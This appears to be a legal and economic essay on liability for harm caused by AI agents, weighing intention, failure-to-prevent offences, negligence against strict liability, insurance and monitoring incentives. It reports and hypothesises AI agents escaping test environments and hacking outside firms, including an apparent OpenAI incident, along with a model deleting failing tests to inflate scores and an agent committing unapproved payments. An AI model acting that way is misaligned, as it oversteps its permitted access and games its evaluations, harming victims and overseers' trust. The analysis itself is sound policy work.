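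The College said it had never intended its recruiters to misbehave, but all the judges rejected its appeal. Justice Gordon drew on Bant's work, reasoning that companies "think" and act through systems, and inferred that the College had intended what it had redesigned its system to achieve. Justice Edelman held that a company can have an intention that no individual in it had, and his reasoning also covered the actions of automated processes. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility* (2024), Bant cites four of the seven judges in support of her model.

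The case was civil, and the consumer law involved expressly covers a "system of conduct". Justice Edelman thought the principles mattered for criminal law too, but a criminal court might well be more cautious.

### Does training that rewards cheating count?

A developer trains an agent by setting it tasks and rewarding good results. This training is a system in Bant's sense, as is a sales team's bonus scheme. Justice Gordon's examples of evidence about a company's system include pay and promotion criteria and the default settings of automated programs, and a training reward partly resembles both.

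A system can produce a result that its owner did not intend. Justice Edelman defined intention as choosing something either as an end or as a means to an end, so merely foreseeing a result is not enough. A man who flies from London to Manchester to escape pursuers intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be.

Suppose a model learns to get high scores for its programming by deleting the tests it would fail. If the developer has not noticed, the training is faulty but the developer does not intend the cheating. If the developer has noticed and is trying to stop it, the cheating is a side effect the developer foresees but has not chosen. If the developer keeps the reward unchanged because inflated scores help to sell the model, the cheating is a means to higher sales, and the developer closely resembles the College.

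OpenAI found that one of its training runs had reinforced cheating, but nothing it has published suggests that it left the reward unchanged because it benefited from the cheating. Cheating made its test results less useful. Even a developer that wanted its model to cheat on tests would not necessarily want it to break into another company. A court would have to describe the purpose of the training very broadly to find an intention to hack.

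The July test resembles the College's case in that OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. But the College made money from the unsuitable students who enrolled as a result, while OpenAI gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face. Bant has also applied her theory to Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used to demand repayment of welfare benefits. She argues that its design shows more than the mistakes and ignorance that ministers and officials claimed. Robodebt is an easier case than an AI agent because people chose the rules it followed.

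Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never been simply a matter of what was in someone's mind, so they would accept that a company can intend what no person intended. Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss Bant's theory as a fiction. But it does not make a careless test a deliberate attack, and carelessness is the more convincing accusation for the July break-in.

### Slabe's proposal

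Slabe, who worked on workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, proposes a new crime that avoids intention altogether. He would require the prosecution to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. Nobody has to show that the system knew or intended anything.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it inside the company counts as deployment.

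The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm. Slabe took the structure from section 199 but removed the requirement for an underlying crime, the requirement that makes section 199 so weak against AI agents. He prefers this to treating the AI as an employee, partly because under that approach a company's safeguards would make no difference to its guilt.

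Suppose a lab reduces the usual tendency of a thousand hacking agents to refuse, then tests them on isolated computers. The agents get out and disable a hospital's network for a day. The prosecutor can easily prove the harm and who built and ran the agents, so the trial is about the lab's precautions. The lab could reasonably say that it had to reduce refusals because it can't measure how well an agent hacks if the agent refuses to do it. But it would need to show that it had compensated with other precautions, such as cutting internet connections, monitoring the agents constantly and stopping the test at the first sign of an escape.

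OpenAI would have difficulty with that defence on the facts it has published. It could point to the isolated computers and the fixes it made before restarting its tests. But although reducing refusals served the test, OpenAI has not explained why it left its monitoring software off.

OpenAI could not face this charge over the July incident, because a new criminal law cannot apply to past conduct. California's suit also criticises how OpenAI was run, but it is civil. A similar incident in the future might not qualify for the charge. Slabe does not say where the threshold should be, and one high enough to exclude trivial accidents might also exclude the theft of some credentials and a limited amount of data.

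The second element also has a gap, because it requires a company to have both developed and deployed the agent. A hospital that buys an agent and uses it recklessly has only deployed it. In Singapore's invented case, Company Y assembled Alice's assistant from other firms' parts, and its lawyers would surely argue about whether that counts as developing it. Changing the wording to "developed *or* deployed" would close the gap, but each company would then need a defence suited to what it could control.

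### Making the company prove its innocence

In a criminal trial the prosecution normally has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Slabe describes his proposed offence as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed. The prosecution would therefore not have to prove what makes the company blameworthy, which is that its precautions were unreasonable. A jury that thought the precautions were as likely to be reasonable as not would have to convict.

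Slabe answers that the company holds the evidence. There are also precedents for putting the burden of proof on the defendant. British employers charged under health and safety law must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, a rule the Court of Appeal upheld in 2002. The US Supreme Court lets legislatures make defendants prove some defences, as in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), though the prosecution must still prove every element of the crime.

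Reversing the burden of proof is easier to accept when the defendant is a company, which cannot go to prison. But Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because convicting blameless companies would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express, and his own rule carries the same risk to a lesser degree. A milder rule would require the company to produce evidence of its precautions but leave the prosecution to prove they were inadequate. This would bring the logs and test results into court without requiring an undecided jury to convict.

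### Which precautions are reasonable?

Slabe writes that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about". This is too confident, because nobody has yet settled what a responsible lab does. A factory owner can look up how to guard a machine, but no comparable rulebook exists for testing agents that may try to escape. Companies ought to be able to find out in advance what the criminal law requires of them.

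Recent state laws might help, because a prosecutor could compare the safety framework a lab published with what it did. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers of frontier models to publish such a framework and follow it, and New York has passed a similar law. California's frameworks must cover dangers from models that a company uses only internally, so they are relevant to a test like OpenAI's.

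A framework should not be the whole standard, because the company writes it. If it were, a lab that promised very little could meet its standard easily, while one that promised a lot could commit a crime by falling slightly short. The frameworks also focus on catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state laws arguably did not even require anyone to report the Hugging Face incident.

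A court could more sensibly treat a broken promise as strong evidence against the lab, without treating a kept promise as a complete defence. Official guidance would be better still. The British government published some before the fraud offence took effect, on topics such as risk assessment, training and monitoring. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took, which would give courts something to examine besides policies. In some cases the lack of a settled standard hardly matters, because a lab should already know to switch on a monitor it has built.

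### Precautions that exist only on paper

A company might respond to Slabe's offence by producing manuals instead of making its agents safer. Captain Cook College's contracts required recruiters to behave fairly, and the College trained and quizzed them, kept registers of complaints, and dismissed some who misbehaved. But the courts looked at whether these measures worked. The appeal judges found no evidence that any of the College's officers believed the measures protected students effectively, and noted that the College had dropped the two measures proven to reduce the risk.

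The College's own enrolment figures made this fairly easy to see. Running an AI agent repeatedly with and without a safeguard could provide similar evidence. A company's internal procedures, such as a rule that staff must report strange behaviour to someone with the power to stop a test, will be harder to test. Slabe mentions the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits, among other things. Auditors could check such procedures before anyone was hurt, but only if they looked at what staff did as well as the written rules.

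### Blaming the person at the top

The law can punish whoever was in charge of an organisation instead of judging the organisation itself. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs, although nobody had proved he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had left the matter to employees he trusted. The Court held that having the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failing to do so was enough to convict him.

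Under *Park*, an officer can defend himself by arguing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. He has to produce some evidence of this, but the government must still prove his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. This is close to the milder rule suggested above for companies.

If a law like this covered AI, a lab's leaders could not protect themselves by staying ignorant. Senior people at OpenAI who never heard about the message board would have had a strong personal reason to make sure such warnings reached them. But this is a harsh way to encourage communication, because it can mean prison. Park was fined only $250 in total, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. Prison is hard to justify for someone who was merely in charge of a team whose agents did something new. It is easier to justify if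 the officer had received a specific warning, as Park had about another of his warehouses.

### Blaming the person nearest

In practice, the blame may go to someone much more junior, as it did after the 2018 Uber crash. The self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US investigators found that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had recently cut the crew from two people to one. Uber banned phone use, but managers seldom checked the recordings from inside the cars.

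The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez did do something wrong. But Uber had made her the last safeguard in a system where she seldom had to intervene, and people are bad at watching for hours for something that almost never happens. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. At an AI lab, this person could be the engineer who clicks "approve" on hundreds of an agent's requests a day, or the on-call employee who advised in June that OpenAI's test did not need to stop.

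Under Slabe's offence, Uber would have had to defend its own decisions in court, assuming one death met the threshold. But a defence of reasonable precautions gives a company a reason to say that its rules were good and that a junior employee broke them, as Tesco said of its store manager. A court should be slow to accept this when the company had good reason to expect the human would stop paying attention.

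## How does each rule change what developers do?

Cutting a test crew from two people to one, as Uber did before the crash in Tempe, saves a salary and makes an accident more likely. A company that cares only about money will compare the saving with what it expects to pay for accidents, and the liability rule largely determines what it will pay. Real companies also worry about their reputations, and most of their employees don't want to hurt anyone. But if a rule makes carelessness profitable, safety depends on those other motives.

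### An invented test run

Economists usually compare liability rules with a model that Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School developed. In the version that Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out, a company spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care is the one that minimises *x + p(x)h*, which is the cost of the care plus the expected harm. (Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.)

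Suppose a developer is about to test some hacking agents. All the figures here are invented. If the agents escape, they will do $100 million of damage. The chance of this is 2%, so the expected harm is $2 million. A safeguard costing $1 million would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to $0.5 million. It would therefore prevent $1.5 million of expected harm for $1 million, and the developer ought to buy it. Whether it does depends on what it expects to pay:

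| Rule | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2 million | $1.5 million | Buys it |
| Negligence, if a court can check for the safeguard | $2 million | $1 million | Buys it |
| Negligence, if a court cannot check | Nothing | $1 million | Skips it |
| Strict liability, if the developer has only $50 million | $1 million | $1.25 million | Skips it |

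Strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to work out which precautions are worthwhile, so courts don't have to. Under negligence, a court has to know what a reasonable developer would have done and what this one did. Shavell's example of a precaution that courts can't observe is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. An AI lab's equivalent might be how attentively its staff read the agents' transcripts. But labs keep far more records than drivers do, so a court could check many of their precautions, such as whether their monitoring software was on.

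Negligence law also gives developers little reason to buy safeguards that help only some of the time. Suppose another safeguard costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of an escape from 2% to 1.2%. It would prevent $800,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But it would stop only 40% of escapes, and a victim normally has to show that the missing safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Without better evidence about the particular escape, every victim would lose, and the developer could skip the safeguard without having to pay damages for doing so. This matters for AI agents because nobody has a safeguard that works every time, so labs have to combine several imperfect ones.

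### Whether to run the test at all

Now suppose the test is worth $1.3 million to the developer before it pays for the safeguard. The safeguard costs $1 million and leaves $0.5 million of expected harm, so the test costs $1.5 million in total, which is more than it is worth. Under negligence, the developer pays for the safeguard but owes nothing if the agents escape anyway, so it runs the test and gains $0.3 million. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the remaining expected harm and would lose $0.2 million, so it cancels the test.

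Shavell first developed this distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). For an AI developer, the amount includes how many agents it runs and for how long. A court hearing a negligence claim over OpenAI's July test would ask whether the safeguards were reasonable, but would be much less likely to ask whether OpenAI could have learned as much with a tenth as many agents. This is part of Weil's argument against a negligence rule.

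Strict liability leads the developer to the right decision only if the developer receives the test's benefits as well as bearing its costs. If the results would be worth another $0.5 million to other labs, the test is worth running, but a developer under strict liability still wouldn't run it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because AI has benefits that go to people other than the developer. His argument seems stronger for safety research that a lab publishes than for a booking assistant, whose users can pay for what they get.

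The model also assumes that the developer knows the odds. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether a test has a 2% or a 0.2% chance of going badly wrong. A developer that believed the lower figure would expect the safeguard to save only about $150,000, so it would skip the safeguard even under strict liability. An overconfident company may make better decisions under a rule that lets a court review its judgment. But courts also make mistakes, and Shavell shows that a company worried about those mistakes may take more care than the law requires.

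### Companies that cannot pay

A developer with $50 million cannot lose more than that, however much damage its agents do. Without the safeguard, it expects to lose 2% of $50 million, or $1 million. The safeguard reduces this to $0.25 million, so it costs $1 million but saves the developer only $0.75 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric company that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because the company has only $100 million to lose.

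Under strict liability, the developer would need about $67 million before the safeguard paid for itself. Under negligence, it would need only $50 million, provided a court can check for the safeguard. Strict liability therefore produces less care from companies with assets between those two amounts. For example, a developer with $60 million that skipped the safeguard would expect to pay $1.2 million in damages. Buying the safeguard for $1 million would save it money under negligence, because it would no longer be liable at all, but not under strict liability, where the safeguard would reduce expected damages by only $0.9 million.

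*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites a study of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990, in which 35.7% could not afford to compensate for the harm they had done. The biggest AI developers could easily pay $100 million, but many of the start-ups that build agents on their models could not.

A legal cap on liability has the same effect as a lack of assets. If a rich developer owed no more than the $50 million in a digital peculium, or put its hacking agents in a separate company with assets of $50 million, it would skip the safeguard too. A higher cap helps only up to a point. Suppose a second safeguard costs $300,000 and cuts the chance of an escape from 0.5% to 0.1%. It prevents $400,000 of expected harm, but a developer with a cap of $70 million would save only $280,000 in expected liability, so it would skip this safeguard. The owners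 of the AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose would make the same calculation, except where a court was willing to set their limited liability aside.

There is good evidence that companies respond to such limits. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder in some parts of the country to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. In "The Limits of Limited Liability" (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9% relative to others, apparently because the companies invested less in controlling pollution and not because they produced more. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A lab could move its riskiest agents into a subsidiary more easily than a chemical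 company can move a factory. But because the lab's accidents are rare, it would learn less from them about how much it was saving than a chemical company learns from its factory's regular emissions.

### Rules that depend on what people know

Under the identification doctrine, a company can become criminally liable because a warning reached a senior manager. If an engineer reports that agents attacked an outside firm in an earlier test, and the head of research approves another test anyway, she may be reckless, and so may the company. A company that wanted only to avoid prosecution would tell its engineers to sort out such problems among themselves, and it would let AI agents make more of the decisions its managers now make.

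Managers who are kept uninformed make worse decisions, and their ignorance doesn't protect the company against a claim that doesn't depend on what they knew. A company that is strictly liable for damages will pay for the break-in whether or not the head of research heard about the earlier one, so it has good reason to tell her. The incentive to keep her ignorant is therefore most worrying where prosecution is the only serious threat. Britain's newer senior manager test makes this tactic harder, because a head of research would probably qualify as a senior manager and can hardly do her job without hearing about escaped agents.

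Aggregation gives companies a reason to share warnings between teams. If a court will combine what separate teams know, the company gains nothing by keeping that knowledge apart, and it may as well make someone responsible for putting it together. At OpenAI, such a person might have passed on the news of the message board.

But a company can also reduce its combined knowledge by recording less. It might delete transcripts after a week, or discuss worrying results only by phone. Developers need transcripts to improve their models, so few would stop keeping them. They would be more tempted to stop keeping records that are useful mainly for safety, such as a list of near misses. A court could remove much of this temptation by treating the company as knowing whatever reasonable records would have shown.

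### Precautions that a company can prove

Failure-to-prevent offences give a company an incentive to buy precautions that look good in court, because its defence depends on them. Suppose the developer in the example can spend its $1 million either on experienced staff to read the agents' transcripts, which cuts the chance of an escape to 0.5%, or on a certified compliance programme, which cuts it only to 1.5%. The programme would prevent just $0.5 million of expected harm, less than it costs. If jurors would accept the certificate as a full defence but could not judge the quality of the staff, the developer would buy the programme anyway, whereas under strict liability it would hire the staff.

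*Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that countries should not exempt a company from liability solely for adopting a compliance programme that appears effective. In AI cases, courts could give more credit to test results than to certificates. Developers would then spend more on safeguards they can test. That would be an improvement, but they might still neglect things that are hard to test, such as whether a junior engineer feels able to stop a run.

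A lab that gives bonuses for releasing models on time may encourage staff to overlook warnings. Under a negligence rule, a judge would struggle to say which bonus schemes are careless. Arlen and Kraakman point out that courts do not have to make that judgment under strict liability, because the company must pay for any harm that results from its scheme.

But the managers who design the scheme may not bear that cost, because they might collect their bonuses and leave before the accident. Coffee (2022) describes managers as the people best placed to monitor the company's behaviour but least deterred by corporate penalties. Personal liability for senior officers would address this more directly than a larger fine on shareholders, but it carries the same risk of unfairness as in the cases on food and drug companies.

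### Punishing a company for looking

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argues that strict corporate liability can discourage companies from monitoring their staff, because a company that investigates itself may discover wrongs that nobody else would have found and then have to pay for them.

Arlen and Kraakman illustrate the argument with a company whose employees commit five wrongs if it does not monitor them. The authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each wrong, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, its employees commit only three wrongs, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company now expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring, so it does not monitor. A bigger fine discourages monitoring further, because the company expects to pay half a fine more if it monitors.

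The result depends on the numbers. If monitoring prevented four of the five wrongs, the company would expect to pay only half a fine, and might well choose to monitor. Monitoring may also prevent more wrongs when applied to AI agents. Employees in the example behave better because they fear getting caught, whereas a lab that monitors an agent can stop it in the middle of a task or retrain the model. If the lab prevents a break-in this way, it does not have to pay for one.

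Arlen's argument applies better to a lab that searches its old records. Anthropic found three intrusions when it reviewed its earlier tests. The review could help prevent the next intrusion but could not undo those three, and it gave any victims evidence they might otherwise never have had. If the losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted become the main evidence in California's case, other labs may decide it is safer not to count their own.

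For most misconduct, Arlen and Kraakman prefer to set a high fine and reduce it for companies that monitor, investigate and report properly. These companies would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. Suppose each of the wrongs in their example does $10 million of harm and monitoring costs $4 million. A company that monitors would face a fine of $20 million for each wrong the authorities detect. It would expect to pay $30 million in fines and $34 million in total. If the fine for a company that had not monitored were $60 million, that company would expect to pay $60 million, so it would be much better off monitoring.

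The reduced fine is meant to make the company bear the full cost of the harm on average. If good monitoring excused the company completely, it would have no reason to run fewer dangerous tests, which is also the problem with negligence. The same objection applies to a policy in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) that would give AI companies immunity in exchange for measures such as audits and disclosure. Immunity might make companies report more honestly, but they would no longer pay for the harm they reported.

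Arlen and Kraakman also consider letting companies report wrongs on condition that prosecutors don't use the information against them. They doubt that companies would believe such a promise, since prosecutors could hardly forget what they had learned. Their own remedy requires a court to know what good monitoring looks like and roughly how likely the authorities were to detect the wrong, and for AI agents the court would be guessing at both. A court could more easily cut the penalty sharply for prompt reporting and raise it sharply for concealment, although this would not reward a company for looking hard for wrongs.

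### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In early 2026, while Sebastian Heyneman slept, his AI agent tried to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship, which Heyneman could not afford. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts the case from a New York Times report.

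Heyneman could have stayed awake to watch the agent, but its maker could have protected every customer at once by blocking large payments until the user approved them. Economists call the person who can prevent an accident at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider", an idea they associate with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If a developer can fix a dangerous behavior for $10 million and 1,000 businesses use its model, the fix costs $10,000 per business. Making each business spend $50,000 on its own protection instead would be wasteful.

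But the developer isn't always the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A business knows that its agent can reach the payroll, and it can remove that access in a few minutes, while the developer may not know what the agent can reach. Shavell notes that the idea of a single least-cost avoider assumes that one party's precautions alone can prevent the accident. With AI agents, the developer and the deployer usually both need to take precautions, and victims may too. If Z, the cloud provider in Singapore's example, could recover every loss however poor its security was, it would have no financial reason to improve that security. A strict liability rule therefore needs a defence for cases in which the victim was careless.

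Dividing strict liability between companies can weaken everyone's incentives to prevent harm. Suppose the developer and the deployer of the hacking agents each pay half of the $100 million loss. The $1 million safeguard now reduces the developer's expected liability by only $0.75 million, so the developer skips the safeguard, as it would if it had only $50 million to pay with. A negligence rule avoids this problem because a careless developer would pay the whole loss if the deployer had been careful.

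The two companies could also solve the problem by contract. The safeguard would save the deployer $0.75 million as well, so the deployer could offer to pay half the safeguard's price, and both would gain. If companies could always make such bargains cheaply and pay what they owed, it would matter little for safety which of them the law made liable. For example, if only Company Y, which sold Alice her assistant, were liable to victims, Y would pay more for a safer model or insist that the model's developer promise to cover Y's losses (an indemnity).

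A start-up usually has to accept a large developer's standard terms, though, and it may not be able to tell a safe model from one that merely behaves well in tests. Shavell shows that without liability a company has no financial reason to pay for safety that its customers cannot see. Even well-informed customers mostly want protection for themselves, so market pressure will do more to stop Alice's assistant from booking the wrong class than to stop it from hacking Z.

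Contracts can also move the cost to someone who cannot pay it. Y's terms try to do this to Alice, but Y would still owe Z any damages and could recover very little from her, so Y keeps most of its reason to be careful. The danger is greater when a rich developer arranges its business so that only a small deployer is liable to victims. Shavell's usual answer is to make the party with money and some control over the risk pay for harm done by the party without money, as the law makes employers pay for harm done by their employees.

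### Making companies insure

A developer with $50 million has little financial reason to insure against a $100 million loss. Without the safeguard, a fair premium for full coverage would be $2 million, but an uninsured developer expects to lose only $1 million. Half the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

A government could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer could check for the safeguard, it would charge $2 million without the safeguard and $0.5 million with it. The developer would buy the safeguard and also cancel a test worth only $1.3 million. If the insurer could not check, it would charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured developer would have no reason to spend $1 million on safety. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers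 can observe it and to weaken it when they cannot.

Some encouraging evidence comes from Texas, which in the early 2000s began to enforce a requirement that oil and gas producers post a bond or similar security, so that they could not escape cleanup costs by going bankrupt. "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow" (Judson Boomhower, 2019) found that small producers then did much less environmental damage and produced less, while most large ones hardly changed. Like the small producers, start-ups that run agents have little to lose. But leaking wells are a familiar risk, whereas insurers have almost no experience with AI agents that break into servers.

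Insurers have been cautious so far. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, were asking regulators to let them exclude AI claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. A few specialists have begun to cover AI losses. Armilla, for example, began selling cover in 2025, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform badly.

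Insurers already face the risk of many claims at once from one flawed model. Some AI disasters could also cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than anyone will insure, according to *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024). If a government required insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban the activity for all companies except those rich enough to cover their own losses. That might be sensible for tests of hacking agents, but for ordinary office software it would mostly protect the largest developers from competition.

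### Losses that nobody could pay

Weil and his colleagues would also expand punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to cover risks too large to insure. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, so courts would charge it for that risk when something smaller goes wrong.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer could never pay $1 trillion. Suppose the system also has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage in much the same way. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, the developer would expect to pay $100 million for the larger risk too.

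Punitive damages for the near miss give the developer a reason to prevent the catastrophe only if the same precautions prevent both. Otherwise, the developer can avoid the $100 million award by preventing only the near miss. It might train a model not to cause small, noticeable trouble without making it any safer when the stakes are high. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the award should have been $1 billion.

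American law would also be an obstacle. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 1,000 times the compensation. Even if courts allowed such awards, some states forbid insurance against punitive damages, so insurers there could not help control the risk.

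A less controversial economic argument supports extra damages when wrongdoers often escape liability. If victims can trace only one in four break-ins by AI agents to the company responsible, damages of four times the loss would make companies pay for the full loss on average. This also requires an estimate, but of something investigators can observe. If companies owed only ordinary damages for harm by agents that were easy to trace, they would also have a strong reason to label their agents.

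The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires the operator of a large American nuclear reactor to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that. The cap weakens their incentive to prevent accidents, as the model predicts, but the shared fund gives each operator a reason to care about the safety of the others. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants.

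A similar fund might lead AI labs to press one another to report near misses. But AI labs compete much more fiercely than power companies do, and would be reluctant to let rivals inspect unreleased models. The fund would also have no effect on developers in other countries, or on people who run downloaded models, unless governments found a way to include them.

### What happened when liability changed elsewhere

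Studies of other activities suggest that liability affects safety. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) examined traffic deaths across the United States from 1970 to 1998, when many states introduced "no-fault" schemes that limited drivers' liability to one another. They estimated that the reduction in liability increased deaths by about 6%. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes because they may be hurt. A lab whose agents attack a stranger faces no comparable danger, so liability could matter more to it.

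Liability can also lead people to spend money on precautions that do little good. American service members on active duty cannot sue for negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) used this difference to find suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Medicine has much more settled standards than AI safety, so that figure may underestimate how much AI companies would spend just to look careful.

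A study of small aircraft shows why it matters who controls the risk. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that planes became less likely to have an accident once their manufacturers were exempt, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. People who set tasks for AI agents might likewise be more careful if they could not expect compensation for their own losses. But the finding doesn't justify denying Z a claim, because Z is more like someone whose house a plane falls on than like the plane's owner or pilot.

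AI companies often warn that liability will stop useful innovation, and some evidence supports this. Around 1990, patients with faulty medical implants began suing the large chemical companies that had supplied the materials, partly because an implant maker had gone bankrupt. Some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found a large drop in patents for implants compared with other medical devices, but no significant change in patents for the materials themselves. Implants were a tiny market for the suppliers, so they could leave it with little loss. A model developer could not give up on agents so easily, but it might refuse to supply small companies that wanted to use them in hospitals or banks.

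The case for adding criminal penalties is less certain. *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation* (Khanna, 2004) reported that studies, including Khanna's own, had found little reason to think that corporate criminal liability added much to the deterrence from civil liability. That research is old, and it concerned companies that could usually be sued for the same conduct. A criminal penalty might deter more where a civil claim would fail, as Z's might.

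As of early December 2026, no known study had measured whether the threat of liability changed how much AI companies spent on safety. In August, three months before California sued, OpenAI described the changes it would make. It may have been trying to avoid a lawsuit, but it had also just embarrassed itself in front of its customers. Researchers will find it hard to separate such motives by comparing states, as Cohen and Dehejia did with drivers, because AI developers usually release the same model everywhere.
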